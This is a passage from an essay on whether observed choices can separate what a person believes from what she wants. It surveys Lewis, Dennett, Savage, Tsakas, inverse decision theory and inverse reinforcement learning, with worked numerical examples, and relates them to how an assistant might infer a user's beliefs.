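The condition covers evidence she never actually receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying the umbrella lowers the colleague's utility by 1 unit. In the rain model, getting soaked would lower it by 10 and she doesn't mind the sun, so she takes the umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 0.1. This morning she puts it at 0.3. In the shade model, an afternoon in strong sun would lower her utility by 10, and she puts the chance of that at 0.8. Both models predict that she takes the umbrella. If she had heard a forecast of unbroken sunshine that lowered her probability of rain to 0.02 and raised her probability of strong sun to 0.95, she would have left the umbrella at home in the rain model but still taken it in the shade model. How she would have responded to the forecast is a fact about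 her even if she never hears it. Elliott makes the same point with a man who fears clowns. His fear consists partly in a tendency to run from red noses and silly shoes, and he has that tendency even if he never encounters a clown.

Lewis expected many rival interpretations to satisfy the principles of fit, so he added principles of humanity. These favour beliefs and wants that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the person's life. They count against attributing to anyone a basic craving for a saucer of mud, or an expectation that unexamined emeralds are grue. They would also count against a model in which the colleague wants, for its own sake, to hold a curved handle on cloudless mornings. But an observer can't use them to choose between rain and shade without knowing something about what she has read or been through, because both are ordinary reasons to carry an umbrella.

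Elliott argues that Lewis required a person's real beliefs to make her only near enough rational, in the imperfect way that people ordinarily expect of each other. Critics have often taken Lewis to mean that her real beliefs are the ones that make her as rational as possible. Suppose the colleague thinks the chance of rain is only 0.05 and takes the umbrella because she is overcautious. An interpreter who wanted to make her perfectly rational would attribute to her a probability of rain high enough for taking the umbrella to make sense. On Elliott's reading, Lewis's interpreter could leave it at 0.05 and accept that she had been a little silly.

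Elliott also denies that Lewis tried to derive beliefs from behaviour alone, or even from behaviour and evidence. Lewis thought beliefs were inner states that cause behaviour, and that a state is a particular belief because of the role it usually plays in creatures of that kind. His later comments support Elliott's reading. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he criticised his original paper for treating Karl too much in isolation, and gave the example of a mass-produced calculator. In a normal calculator of this model, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. A faulty calculator can be in the same state, but with unusual effects. Lewis said that it still has that number in the register, because of what the state does in normal ones.

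On this view, the colleague expects rain if she is in a brain state that forecasts of rain typically cause in people, and that typically makes them take umbrellas and bring in the washing. That would be true even if the shade model made better sense of her own behaviour. Lewis would therefore accept a brain scan, along with facts about other people's brains, as evidence of what she expects.

Elliott defends Lewis well against the charge that he demanded perfect rationality, but Lewis never proved that his principles would leave only one interpretation. According to Elliott, Lewis conjectured in 1974 that no more than one interpretation could satisfy them perfectly, and said that a counterexample would only mean he had left out some of the principles. No example could then refute the conjecture, so it is a weak reason to believe that there is always one correct answer. Lewis did accept that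 mild ties would remain, including the one about "gavagai".

### Dennett's equally good predictions

Daniel Dennett explained belief in terms of prediction. We can use physics to predict what a pot will do on a burner, and we can predict what an alarm clock will do from what its makers designed it to do. For people and good chess computers, it is more practical to assume that they have beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them, an approach Dennett called the intentional stance. In his view, having beliefs is just behaving in ways that the intentional stance can usefully predict. He thought the patterns in such behaviour were real. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he also thought "there can always be a tie for first" between two interpretations, and that no other evidence could break the tie.

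In the umbrella case, Dennett would wait to see what the colleague does next. If she puts it up in the midday sun, the shade pair has predicted better. If the two pairs predicted everything she did and would do equally well, he would say that neither was the truth about her. Lewis could disagree, because a difference inside her head might still favour one of them. His calculator example makes this plausible for a faulty individual in an otherwise normal population. But if both attributions fit everyone else equally well too, comparing her with other people would not help. Lewis would then have to find some other difference in the inner causes of their behaviour, or agree with Dennett that there was no fact about which attribution was correct.

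### What a machine should report

All four philosophers would treat the umbrella, as first described, as an ordinary case of not knowing which pair is correct. The two pairs would lead the colleague to react differently to a forecast of sunshine and to give different answers to a simple question. A machine that watches her leave should therefore report a probability for each pair, say 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for shade, and suggest how to tell them apart, such as by finding out which forecast she read.

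If there were no fact about which pair was correct, those numbers would be misleading, because readers would take them to mean that one pair was true and the machine was unsure which. Lewis described two ways to talk about a person's beliefs when interpretations tie. The first is to attribute only what the interpretations agree on, which here is that the colleague expects to be outdoors and wants something over her head. The second, which he called more daring, is to attribute everything that any of them assigns. The colleague would then believe both that it will rain and that it will stay sunny, a contradiction that neither interpretation contains. The first is clearly better for a machine that has to plan around her beliefs.

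The machine will seldom be able to tell that no fact settles which attribution is correct. It would have to compare the two under all the evidence the programmer might receive and, on Lewis's view, look inside her head as well. It should therefore treat a tie as a gap in its own knowledge unless it has a specific argument that nothing could break the tie. If it wrongly concluded that there was no fact about what she believed, it would stop looking for an answer she could have given in one sentence. Wrongly assuming that there is a fact mostly wastes questions, but people who test the machine can make this mistake too, by writing an answer key that accepts only one of the tied beliefs and marks the other wrong for no good reason.

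## Can choices alone separate what people believe from what they want?

The colleague's umbrella was ambiguous because staying dry and keeping off the sun are both ordinary reasons to carry one. An observer could try to avoid that problem by watching choices where he already knows what she wants. Nearly everyone prefers more money to less, so if she pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, she presumably thinks rain is more likely than not. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti turned this idea into a way of measuring belief in the 1920s and 1930s, and Leonard Savage built a general theory of decision on it in 1954. The method relies on the easily overlooked assumption that an extra dollar is worth as much to her if it rains as if it doesn't.

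### Reading a probability off a bet

Suppose a ticket costs q and pays 1 if some event happens. Someone who gives the event a probability of p expects to gain

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

from buying it. She will buy at any price below p and refuse at any price above it, so an observer who raises the price until she stops buying has found p. Economists call this her subjective probability, because it measures how strongly she believes that the event will happen, whatever its actual frequency.

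The calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable, which may be wrong for large sums. According to *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015), de Finetti's method needed that assumption but Savage's didn't. Savage considered which of two events a person would choose if she won the same prize whichever one she bet on correctly. Whatever the prize is worth to her, she should choose the event she thinks more likely. If she picks rain over drawing a heart from a pack of cards, but picks drawing a red card over rain, her probability of rain lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Finer comparisons narrow the range. Savage proved that preferences that meet certain consistency conditions fit exactly one set of probabilities, provided that the person's utility for a prize doesn't depend on which event occurs.

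Ramsey knew that this proviso mattered, and called events that a person has no stake in "ethically neutral". A card drawn from a pack is usually neutral in this sense, but many of the events that people most want an opinion about are not.

### The wife's bet

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, considers a woman whose husband has Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that has left him completely paralysed. He may or may not recover within a year. She loves him, and extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered. Suppose she gives his recovery a probability of 0.1, and that each dollar would be worth three times as much to her in that case. The most she will pay for a ticket that pays 1 if he recovers is the price q at which her possible gain and her possible loss balance:

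0.1 × 3 × (1 − q) = 0.9 × 1 × q
q = 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25

An observer who ignores her feelings for her husband will conclude that she thinks he has a 25% chance of recovery. Savage's comparison of prizes gives the same wrong answer. A small prize on recovery is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to her. The same prize on drawing a heart is worth 0.25 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), which is also 0.3, so she is indifferent between the two bets.

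The error can be much larger. In Tsakas's version, she will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he is 90% likely to recover. But she would make the same choice if she thought he was 10% likely to recover and money would be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered as if he stayed paralysed.

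More bets won't reveal which is true. To see why, let p(s) be the probability she gives to a state of the world s, such as "he recovers", and let u(s, x) be the utility of receiving x in that state. If she maximises expected utility, her choices depend only on

sum over states s of p(s) × u(s, x)

where x is whatever the option she is considering pays in each state. Now choose any positive number k(s) for each state, and let K be the sum of p(s)k(s) over all the states. Define a new belief and a new utility:

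p′(s) = p(s) × k(s) / K
u′(s, x) = u(s, x) × K / k(s)

The new probabilities are positive wherever the old ones were, and dividing by K makes them add up to 1. When we multiply p′(s) by u′(s, x), both k(s) and K cancel, which leaves p(s) × u(s, x). So every option has the same expected utility as before, and every choice stays the same.

For the wife, take k = 3 if her husband recovers and k = 1 if he doesn't. Then K = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The probability of recovery becomes 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, and a dollar becomes worth 1.2 in both states. This is the observer's mistaken model of her, and it predicts what she would pay for any bet on her husband's recovery just as well as the true model does.

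Watching the wife react to news doesn't separate the two models either, although imagining a forecast of sunshine did separate the two explanations of the umbrella. Suppose she hears a test result that is twice as likely if her husband is going to recover than if he isn't. In the true model, her odds on recovery go from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 0.18. In the mistaken model, they go from 1:3 to 2:3, a probability of 0.4. Both models predict that she will now pay up to 0.40 for the ticket. Their predictions will match after any evidence, as long as she updates by Bayes' rule and the evidence has the same probability in each state under both models.

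A difference in what someone believes can be offset by a difference in what she wants, so that every choice stays the same. This could be true of anyone who cares how an uncertain matter turns out for reasons beyond any bet she has made on it, so it doesn't require a strange person or a contrived language.

### When the bets give a warning

Sometimes a person's bets do show that something is wrong. Baccelli discusses a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, and a decision theorist tries to infer it from his bets. Suppose he gives each outcome a probability of one half.

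If Mr Smith would become more cautious about money after her death, his bets will be inconsistent. Suppose he gives her death a probability of 0.5, and x dollars are worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies. He can bet on her death or on an event of probability 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. For a prize of $9, he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Savage's conditions rule out this reversal, since the size of the prize shouldn't affect which event seems likelier. The theorist therefore knows that he can't infer Mr Smith's beliefs from his bets.

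If Mr Smith would enjoy everything half as much after her death, there is no reversal, and all of Savage's conditions hold. He will pay up to two thirds of a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if she lives, so the theorist will infer that he gives her a two-thirds chance of living. If her death would leave him so devastated that money meant nothing to him, he would pay almost a full dollar, and the theorist would conclude that he was certain she would live. Consistent betting is therefore not evidence that the theorist has measured his beliefs correctly.

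Savage replied to such cases by redescribing the prizes. Mr Smith wins either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and he can value these differently without any change in his tastes. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory then requires Mr Smith to have preferences about impossible options, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. In his correspondence with the economist Robert Aumann, which Tsakas quotes, Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he would put up with it until somebody found a better answer.

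### Is the ambiguity harmless?

Some decision theorists don't think it matters that choices alone can't separate belief from utility. They argue that if every combination of the two predicts the same choices, we can adopt the most convenient one, in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. On this view, the resulting probabilities are part of a formula that predicts behaviour, and they don't need to match anything in the person's head. Some would add that a person has no beliefs beyond those the formula assigns to her.

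This answer is good for an insurance company that only wants to know what the wife will pay, but bad for anybody who wants to use her opinion. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, imagines that the husband's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and relies on the wife for a well-informed estimate. If the employer infers 90% from her insurance choices when she actually believes 10%, he will wrongly extend the contract, even though his model of her choices is perfect. Mrs Smith would be in a worse position, since she may decide whether to have the operation based on what her husband's bets appear to show.

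A collaborator is nearly always in the employer's position. Suppose the programmer spends an hour backing up her files before she lets the assistant run an update. She may think there is a 10% chance of losing files that would take 20 hours to recreate, or a 1% chance of losing files that would take 200. Either way she expects to lose two hours without a backup, so either belief justifies the hour. An assistant that only has to predict the backup can ignore the difference. But if it knows that the update destroys files about 1% of the time, it should tell her she is overestimating the risk if she holds the first belief. If she holds the second, she already has the risk right, and the assistant should be very careful with her files.

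The ambiguity also affects predictions about other kinds of choice. Tsakas's example is whether the wife will book a holiday for next summer. To predict that, an observer would naturally combine the probability she assigns to her husband's recovery with an estimate of how much she would enjoy the trip with and without him. If the formula used to infer that probability had also included her feelings about money without the observer noticing, the prediction could easily be wrong.

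### Betting on something she doesn't care about

Tsakas's remedy is to find a second uncertain matter, which he calls a proxy. It must be connected with the husband's recovery, but the wife must not care about it once she knows whether he has recovered. In his main example, a clinical trial, the husband gets either a new drug or a placebo, with a 50% chance of each, and nobody tells the wife which. She cares which one he gets only because the drug may help him, so it no longer matters to her once she knows whether he has recovered.

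Suppose she thinks that he has a 0.3 chance of recovering on the drug and, as before, a 0.1 chance on the placebo. Her beliefs about the four possibilities are then:

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Drug | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The observer doesn't know any of these numbers and has to work them out from her bets. He begins by offering her a ticket that pays 1 if her husband took the placebo, on the understanding that the bet counts only if he recovers. Otherwise she gets her money back. The most she will pay satisfies

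3 × 0.05 × (1 − q) = 3 × 0.15 × q
q = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

The bet counts only if he recovers, so money is worth three times as much to her on both sides of this equation. The threes cancel, and the price equals her true probability that he took the placebo, given that he recovers. For the same reason, she would pay up to 0.45/0.80 = 0.5625 for a second ticket that counts only if he stays paralysed.

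Next, the observer uses the fact that she knows the overall chance of a placebo is 0.5. If r is her probability that he recovers in the trial, her two conditional beliefs must average out to that figure:

0.25 × r + 0.5625 × (1 − r) = 0.5
r = 0.0625 / 0.3125 = 0.2

This is her probability of recovery when he might be on the drug. To find what she would believe if there were no trial, the observer calculates her probability of recovery given the placebo:

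0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1

He has inferred her original belief. He can now use it, with the 0.25 she paid for the first bet, to work out that money must be worth three times as much to her if her husband recovers.

Tsakas's result is consistent with the algebra. The woman's choices separate her beliefs from her wants only because the observer already knows one of those beliefs. The mistaken model, in which money is worth the same to her in both states, still predicts all her bets. It gives the placebo tickets the same two prices, and it still implies that she believes recovery on the placebo has a probability of 0.25. But it also implies that she believes the chance of a placebo is only about 0.43, when she has been told that it is 0.5. She would pay no more than 0.43 for an ordinary ticket on the placebo, because the drug makes it likelier that her husband will be well and that money will be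 worth more to her. So the observer rules out the mistaken model by assuming that she believes the 50% figure.

Tsakas lists four conditions that a proxy must meet. She must have no stake in it once the original question has an answer. Some result, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. She must accept the stated probabilities. And she must think that the proxy and the original question are connected, because if the drug were useless, both placebo tickets would sell for 0.5 and any value of r would fit. The observer can use her bets to test the last condition if the first one holds, but has to take the other three on trust. The method also assumes that she maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas describes how an observer could correct for some common updating errors by measuring them in a separate task.

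The observer can't always tell when an assumption has been violated. Suppose the drug has costly side effects that double the value of money to her whether or not he recovers. She will then offer about 0.14 and 0.39 for the two placebo tickets. No average of those numbers can reach 0.5, so the observer will see that he has made a bad assumption. But if the side effects matter to her only when he recovers, the prices will be 0.14 and 0.5625, and the calculation will return a belief of about 0.04 with no sign of error. A placebo can also mislead the observer. If she thinks that hope of a cure alone would raise her husband's chances to 0.15, the calculation will give 0.15. Tsakas therefore supposes that the husband doesn't know he is in a trial.

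If one proxy looks doubtful, the observer can try another. Tsakas suggests a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery. He also suggests a favourable forecast that may have come from an expert or from a charlatan who guesses at random. For the forecast to work as a proxy, the wife must hear that half of the *favourable forecasts* came from experts. If she hears only that half of the doctors are experts, her probability that this forecast came from one will depend on how likely she thinks recovery is, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

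Tsakas compares his proxies to the instrumental variables economists use to estimate causal effects, which let a researcher replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. The comparison is fair, because it is much more believable that a wife doesn't care which pill her recovered husband took than that she doesn't care whether he recovered. But the method requires somebody to set up conditional bets and publish a probability, so an assistant that only watches the programmer work can't use it.

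In an older proposal by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, the observer asks Mr Smith to compare imaginary lotteries, such as "a 70% chance that the operation has succeeded and you have $50, and a 30% chance that it has failed and you have $20". Because each lottery comes with its own probabilities, his answers depend only on how much he wants each outcome. The observer can then divide these utilities out of Mr Smith's ordinary choices, which leaves his beliefs. Baccelli favours this approach and argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. He also admits that nobody can really choose between a world in which his wife has a 70% chance and one in which she has a 40% chance, so the observer has to trust what Mr Smith says he would prefer.

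### Uncertainty about one's own values

A person can also be uncertain about what she ought to want, and her choices may not show it. Imagine that Alice and Bob sit on a committee that decides where a town may build. Alice thinks that there is a single correct way to value the results, but she isn't sure what it is. She gives a probability of 0.7 to a utility function U₁ that counts only human welfare, and 0.3 to a utility function U₂ that counts only wildlife. She votes for whichever plan has the highest value of

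0.7 × U₁ + 0.3 × U₂

Bob has no such doubts. He cares about both people and wildlife, and his utility function happens to be exactly this weighted sum, so he and Alice will vote the same way on every plan. But a helper who found a decisive argument that only human welfare matters should tell Alice, because she would want to change her votes. The same argument would give Bob no reason to change his.

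The example supposes that Alice can't learn anything more for now, because otherwise she would read moral philosophy and Bob wouldn't, which would distinguish them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that an AI could still tell them apart if it had ever seen Alice learn something about morality. He added that the evidence could be much less direct, since even watching her eat breakfast would show a sufficiently intelligent observer something about how her brain works, and therefore about how she would respond to a moral argument. An AI that was unsure whether it was helping someone like Alice or someone like Bob would also have a reason to create situations in which that person could learn.

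Christiano is right that Alice and Bob are easier to separate than the two models of the wife. News about the husband's recovery changes both models in the same way, whereas a moral argument would change Alice's votes but not Bob's. So the observer is unable to tell Alice from Bob only while it sees nothing but their votes and their information stays the same. His breakfast example is harder, because the observer would need a good theory of how people's minds work to get from the breakfast to the argument. Until it has one, an assistant that sees only the votes should at least mention the argument, since telling Bob would do little harm and not telling Alice could harm her a great deal.

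### What uncertain decisions reveal about wants

If an observer already knows what a person believes, the person's uncertainty can make it easier to infer what she wants. This is the main result of Laidlaw and Russell's *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021). The paper studies inverse decision theory, in which an observer watches someone make a series of yes-or-no decisions and tries to work out how she weighs wrongly saying yes against wrongly saying no.

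One of their examples is an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treating is better whenever q is above c. A doctor who treats patients when the probability is 21% but not when it is 19% must have a c of about 0.2, and so considers a missed heart attack about four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

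An observer can learn a doctor's c only from borderline cases, because any doctor will treat someone who is certainly having a heart attack and send home someone who certainly isn't, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell proved that if every case is this certain, no algorithm can find c, however many decisions it is given. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then by their formula, about 185 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are only a tenth as common, the formula requires ten times as many decisions.

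This was surprising because researchers had expected uncertainty to make a hard problem harder. An assistant learns nothing about how the programmer trades speed against safety when she decides not to run a command that would certainly wipe her disk, but it learns a lot from her decision about a command with a small chance of causing trouble. Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to some decision-makers who fall short of the ideal, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate.

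However, they assume that both the doctor and the observer know how likely a heart attack is for a patient with given symptoms. Suppose the doctor believes the risk is twice as high as it really is for patients near his threshold. He still treats when his own estimate reaches 20%, but the true risk is then only 10%. An observer who assumes his beliefs are accurate will set c at 0.1 and conclude that he considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when he really considers it four times as bad. A hospital that acted on this conclusion might try to persuade him to be less cautious, when he needs better information about his patients.

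## What if the person plans or reasons badly?

A woman walks to her gym every morning by the longer of two roads, which takes 15 minutes instead of 10. She may wrongly believe her road is shorter. She may know it is longer and want the exercise. Or she may know both distances and want to arrive quickly, but plan badly, turning left at her front door because the left-hand road starts out towards the gym. A friend would tell her about the shorter road if she had the distances wrong, leave her alone if she wanted the exercise, and perhaps remind her at the door if she was planning badly.

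Bets and medical decisions revealed something about the chooser only because the observer assumed that she picked the option she thought best. If people plan badly, the observer has another unknown to infer from the same actions.

### Inferring wants from a route

Inverse reinforcement learning is a standard way for a machine to infer what someone wants from a series of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a program a reward function, which assigns a utility to each action in each situation, and trains the program to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the actions to the reward function. In the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery,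 and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%.

The simplest methods assume that the person always takes the best action. Many others use a weaker rationality assumption called noisy rationality, under which better actions are more likely:

P(action) is proportional to exp(α × expected utility of the action)

At α = 0 the person acts at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. Suppose each minute saved is worth 1 unit of utility to the walker and α is 0.5. If she cares only about time and knows both distances, she takes the long road about 8% of the time, so a single long walk could be a slip. But the chance of ten in a row is less than one in a hundred billion, and it would be only about one in a thousand even if she chose at random. The method will therefore conclude that she likes the long road. It can't conclude that she is wrong about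 the distances if it assumes, as economists often do, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

Even a perfect planner's behaviour leaves a lot open. With 10 situations and 4 possible actions in each, 30 numbers describe everything a person does. By Rawat and Rust's count, a full explanation needs 431: 30 for her rewards, 400 for her beliefs about where each action leads, and one for her patience. Suppose the observer already knows her beliefs and her patience. He can still add an invented bonus to each place without changing what she does:

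new reward = old reward + β × expected bonus of the next place − bonus of the present place

Here β is the discount factor, which measures how much she values a reward one step later. She loses on leaving a place whatever she gained on entering it, so the bonus never makes one route better than another. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that behaviour determines the reward function only up to a bonus of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general situations and actions, and adds that the rewards for things the person never does are also undetermined.

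This ambiguity is manageable. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments determines her rewards up to a constant, provided we know how she plans.

### Any want fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without that knowledge. They describe a person with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her policy π specifies what she does in every situation. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer can't help. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

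They prove that for every reward function and every policy, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy. The walker's behaviour is therefore compatible with any preference, including wanting to avoid gyms.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They describe three degenerate pairs, which reproduce the behaviour without explaining it sensibly. In the table, R_π gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else.

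| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and just walks this way |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | She wants to make each movement for its own sake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | She hates every movement she makes and always picks what she hates most |

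All of these are nearly as simple as any rival could be. Running a compatible planner on its reward function produces the policy, so, writing K for complexity,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A programmer who has the policy can build any of the degenerate pairs with a few more lines of code. The indifferent pair needs only a reward of zero. The greedy pair needs a check on whether an action matches the policy and a loop that finds the largest number, and the anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

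Reversing both the reward function and the planner can also turn a sensible explanation into an absurd one. Suppose the walker in the intended pair wants exercise and plans well to get it. Now reverse her wants, and give her a planner that does with any reward function what the original would do with its opposite. The reversals cancel, so she behaves exactly as before, but under the new explanation she hates exercise and skilfully arranges to get as much of it as possible. The new pair is about as complex as the intended one.

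A helper that picked the wrong pair could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about learning from corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could cause under any reward function.

They also argue that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to record how biased the person is in every situation. Favouring simpler pairs would therefore rule it out. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any particular pair reflects somebody's judgement as well as the behaviour.

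A critic replied that the argument works only if the intended pair is more complicated than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, and that so far it shows only that the pair is complicated. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might use her real wants. The same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, because one could start the universe as an empty void and write its whole history into the "laws", yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there.

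This criticism is right about the complexity of the intended pair, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer their claim about it as a conjecture. But the criticism doesn't rule out the reversed pair. If writing the minus signs takes five extra bits, and the observer halves a hypothesis's prior for each bit, he will favour the intended pair by 32 to 1. However, which pair is simpler depends on the language, as with "green" and "grue". In a programming language whose basic operation was to minimise, the reversed pair might be shorter.

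### Beliefs as a third factor

In this framework, a false belief is one more fault in the planner. An observer who wants to know what the walker believes has to treat her beliefs, b, as a separate input to the planner, so that p(b, R) = π. The one-line proof still works, and it now shows that for any beliefs, reward function and behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from those beliefs and that reward function.

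Ruling out absurd planners leaves plenty of choice. Let d be the number of extra minutes she believes the long road takes, x the number of minutes the exercise is worth to her, and h the advantage that habit gives the long road, also in minutes. She takes the long road whenever

x + h > d

Her walk gives the observer one inequality with three unknowns. If she thinks the long road is two minutes shorter, d is −2, and x and h can both be zero. If she knows the true distances, d is 5, and either a liking for exercise or a habit worth six minutes would be enough to explain her choice. Or she might think the long road is three minutes longer, with exercise and habit worth two minutes each. An observer who knew that she knew the true distances could at least conclude that exercise and habit were together worth more than five minutes to her.

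If the beliefs we attribute to a person can vary, the same behaviour can fit opposite wants without assuming a perverse planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player has a full house that only four tens would beat, but her opponent has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want to flatter him by losing, and think, from his manner, that he will probably win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and she plans sensibly in either case.

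### Which explanations people give

People don't seriously consider most of these possibilities when they explain each other's actions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models only more ordinary failings. Its agents can have false beliefs, choose noisily, and discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. If k = 1, an agent values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at only 55, but it values $100 in 30 days at about 3.23 and $110 in 31 days at about 3.44. The agent therefore prefers the larger sum now but will prefer the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

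In one example, these agents look for lunch on a grid of streets. A naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The gym walker could have the same reason for taking the longer road, if there is a bakery on the short one.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of the two routes. They knew the agent's beliefs were accurate, and two earlier lunches had suggested it preferred the cafe. They rated several explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for the direct route, and avoiding temptation scored highest for the detour.

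In the second experiment, people had no information about the agent's beliefs or past choices, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one saw the direct route, and forty saw the detour on a map where a noodle shop was now closed. This time people gave false beliefs and simple preferences as explanations more often than temptation. One person wrote that the agent "did not know there was a closer location" of the doughnut shop. Another thought it had gone for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. For both routes, the model's three highest-scoring kinds of explanation were also the three that people gave most often.

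In the third experiment, fifty people saw an agent eat doughnuts twice and reach the cafe once, by the detour. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that it preferred the cafe, and 54% of the subjects thought it did. This suggests that many people do more than count choices, though with a margin of error of 7 points, it isn't good evidence that a majority would agree with the model. The agents were drawings with no real preferences, so the experiments could compare the model with people but couldn't show whether either was right.

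### Good predictions from the wrong explanation

An assistant that never considered a colleague's checklist became almost certain of a wrong conclusion about what the colleague believed, because its hypotheses did not include the true one. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Owain Evans warn that a misspecified model may be hard to notice because it predicts well. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it may score lower. If researchers choose the model that predicts best, they may choose the one that is wrong about what she wants, and find out only when a shortcut to the goal appears and she takes it.

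In one simulation, someone has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and does it on the last day. Each day of waiting carries a small penalty, so a perfectly rational person would either do the work on the first day or never do it. After six days, a model that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the work, whereas a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns that a high probability.

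Observing someone in varied situations doesn't always reveal the error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. Assuming that he values smoking predicts what he does in many situations. But he may be in denial about the harm, or believe that he would start again whatever he did. An assistant that kept offering him cigarettes would be relying on an assumption that predicts his behaviour well but explains it wrongly.

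The calculation may not reveal that a person isn't noisily rational. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any behaviour looks noisily rational under some reward function, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. The method therefore still returns a definite reward function for such a person, but it need not be hers. Rawat and Rust trivially construct one by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. This reward function fits her behaviour perfectly, much as R_π does, but can give wrong predictions when her surroundings change.

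In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that a model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, since a complete model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The practical question is therefore how much harm a small error does.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one. When actions can vary continuously, a person can be as close as one likes to the assumed model and still lead the observer to a badly wrong reward function. But their proof has to construct a person who departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. For better-behaved cases they proved that

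expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × gap between model and person

The gap measures how far the model's probabilities for each action are from the person's, given her true wants. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on wants. The main condition is roughly that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less, raising it further can't make her choose vanilla more. The indifferent planner fails the condition because its behaviour doesn't depend on wants.

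Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated agents with false beliefs, such as one that underestimated how often it would slip off course, and on ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed expert flying would misjudge where they were trying to land. The error in the inferred landing site shrank as the researchers moved the assumed model from expert flying towards the players' real behaviour.

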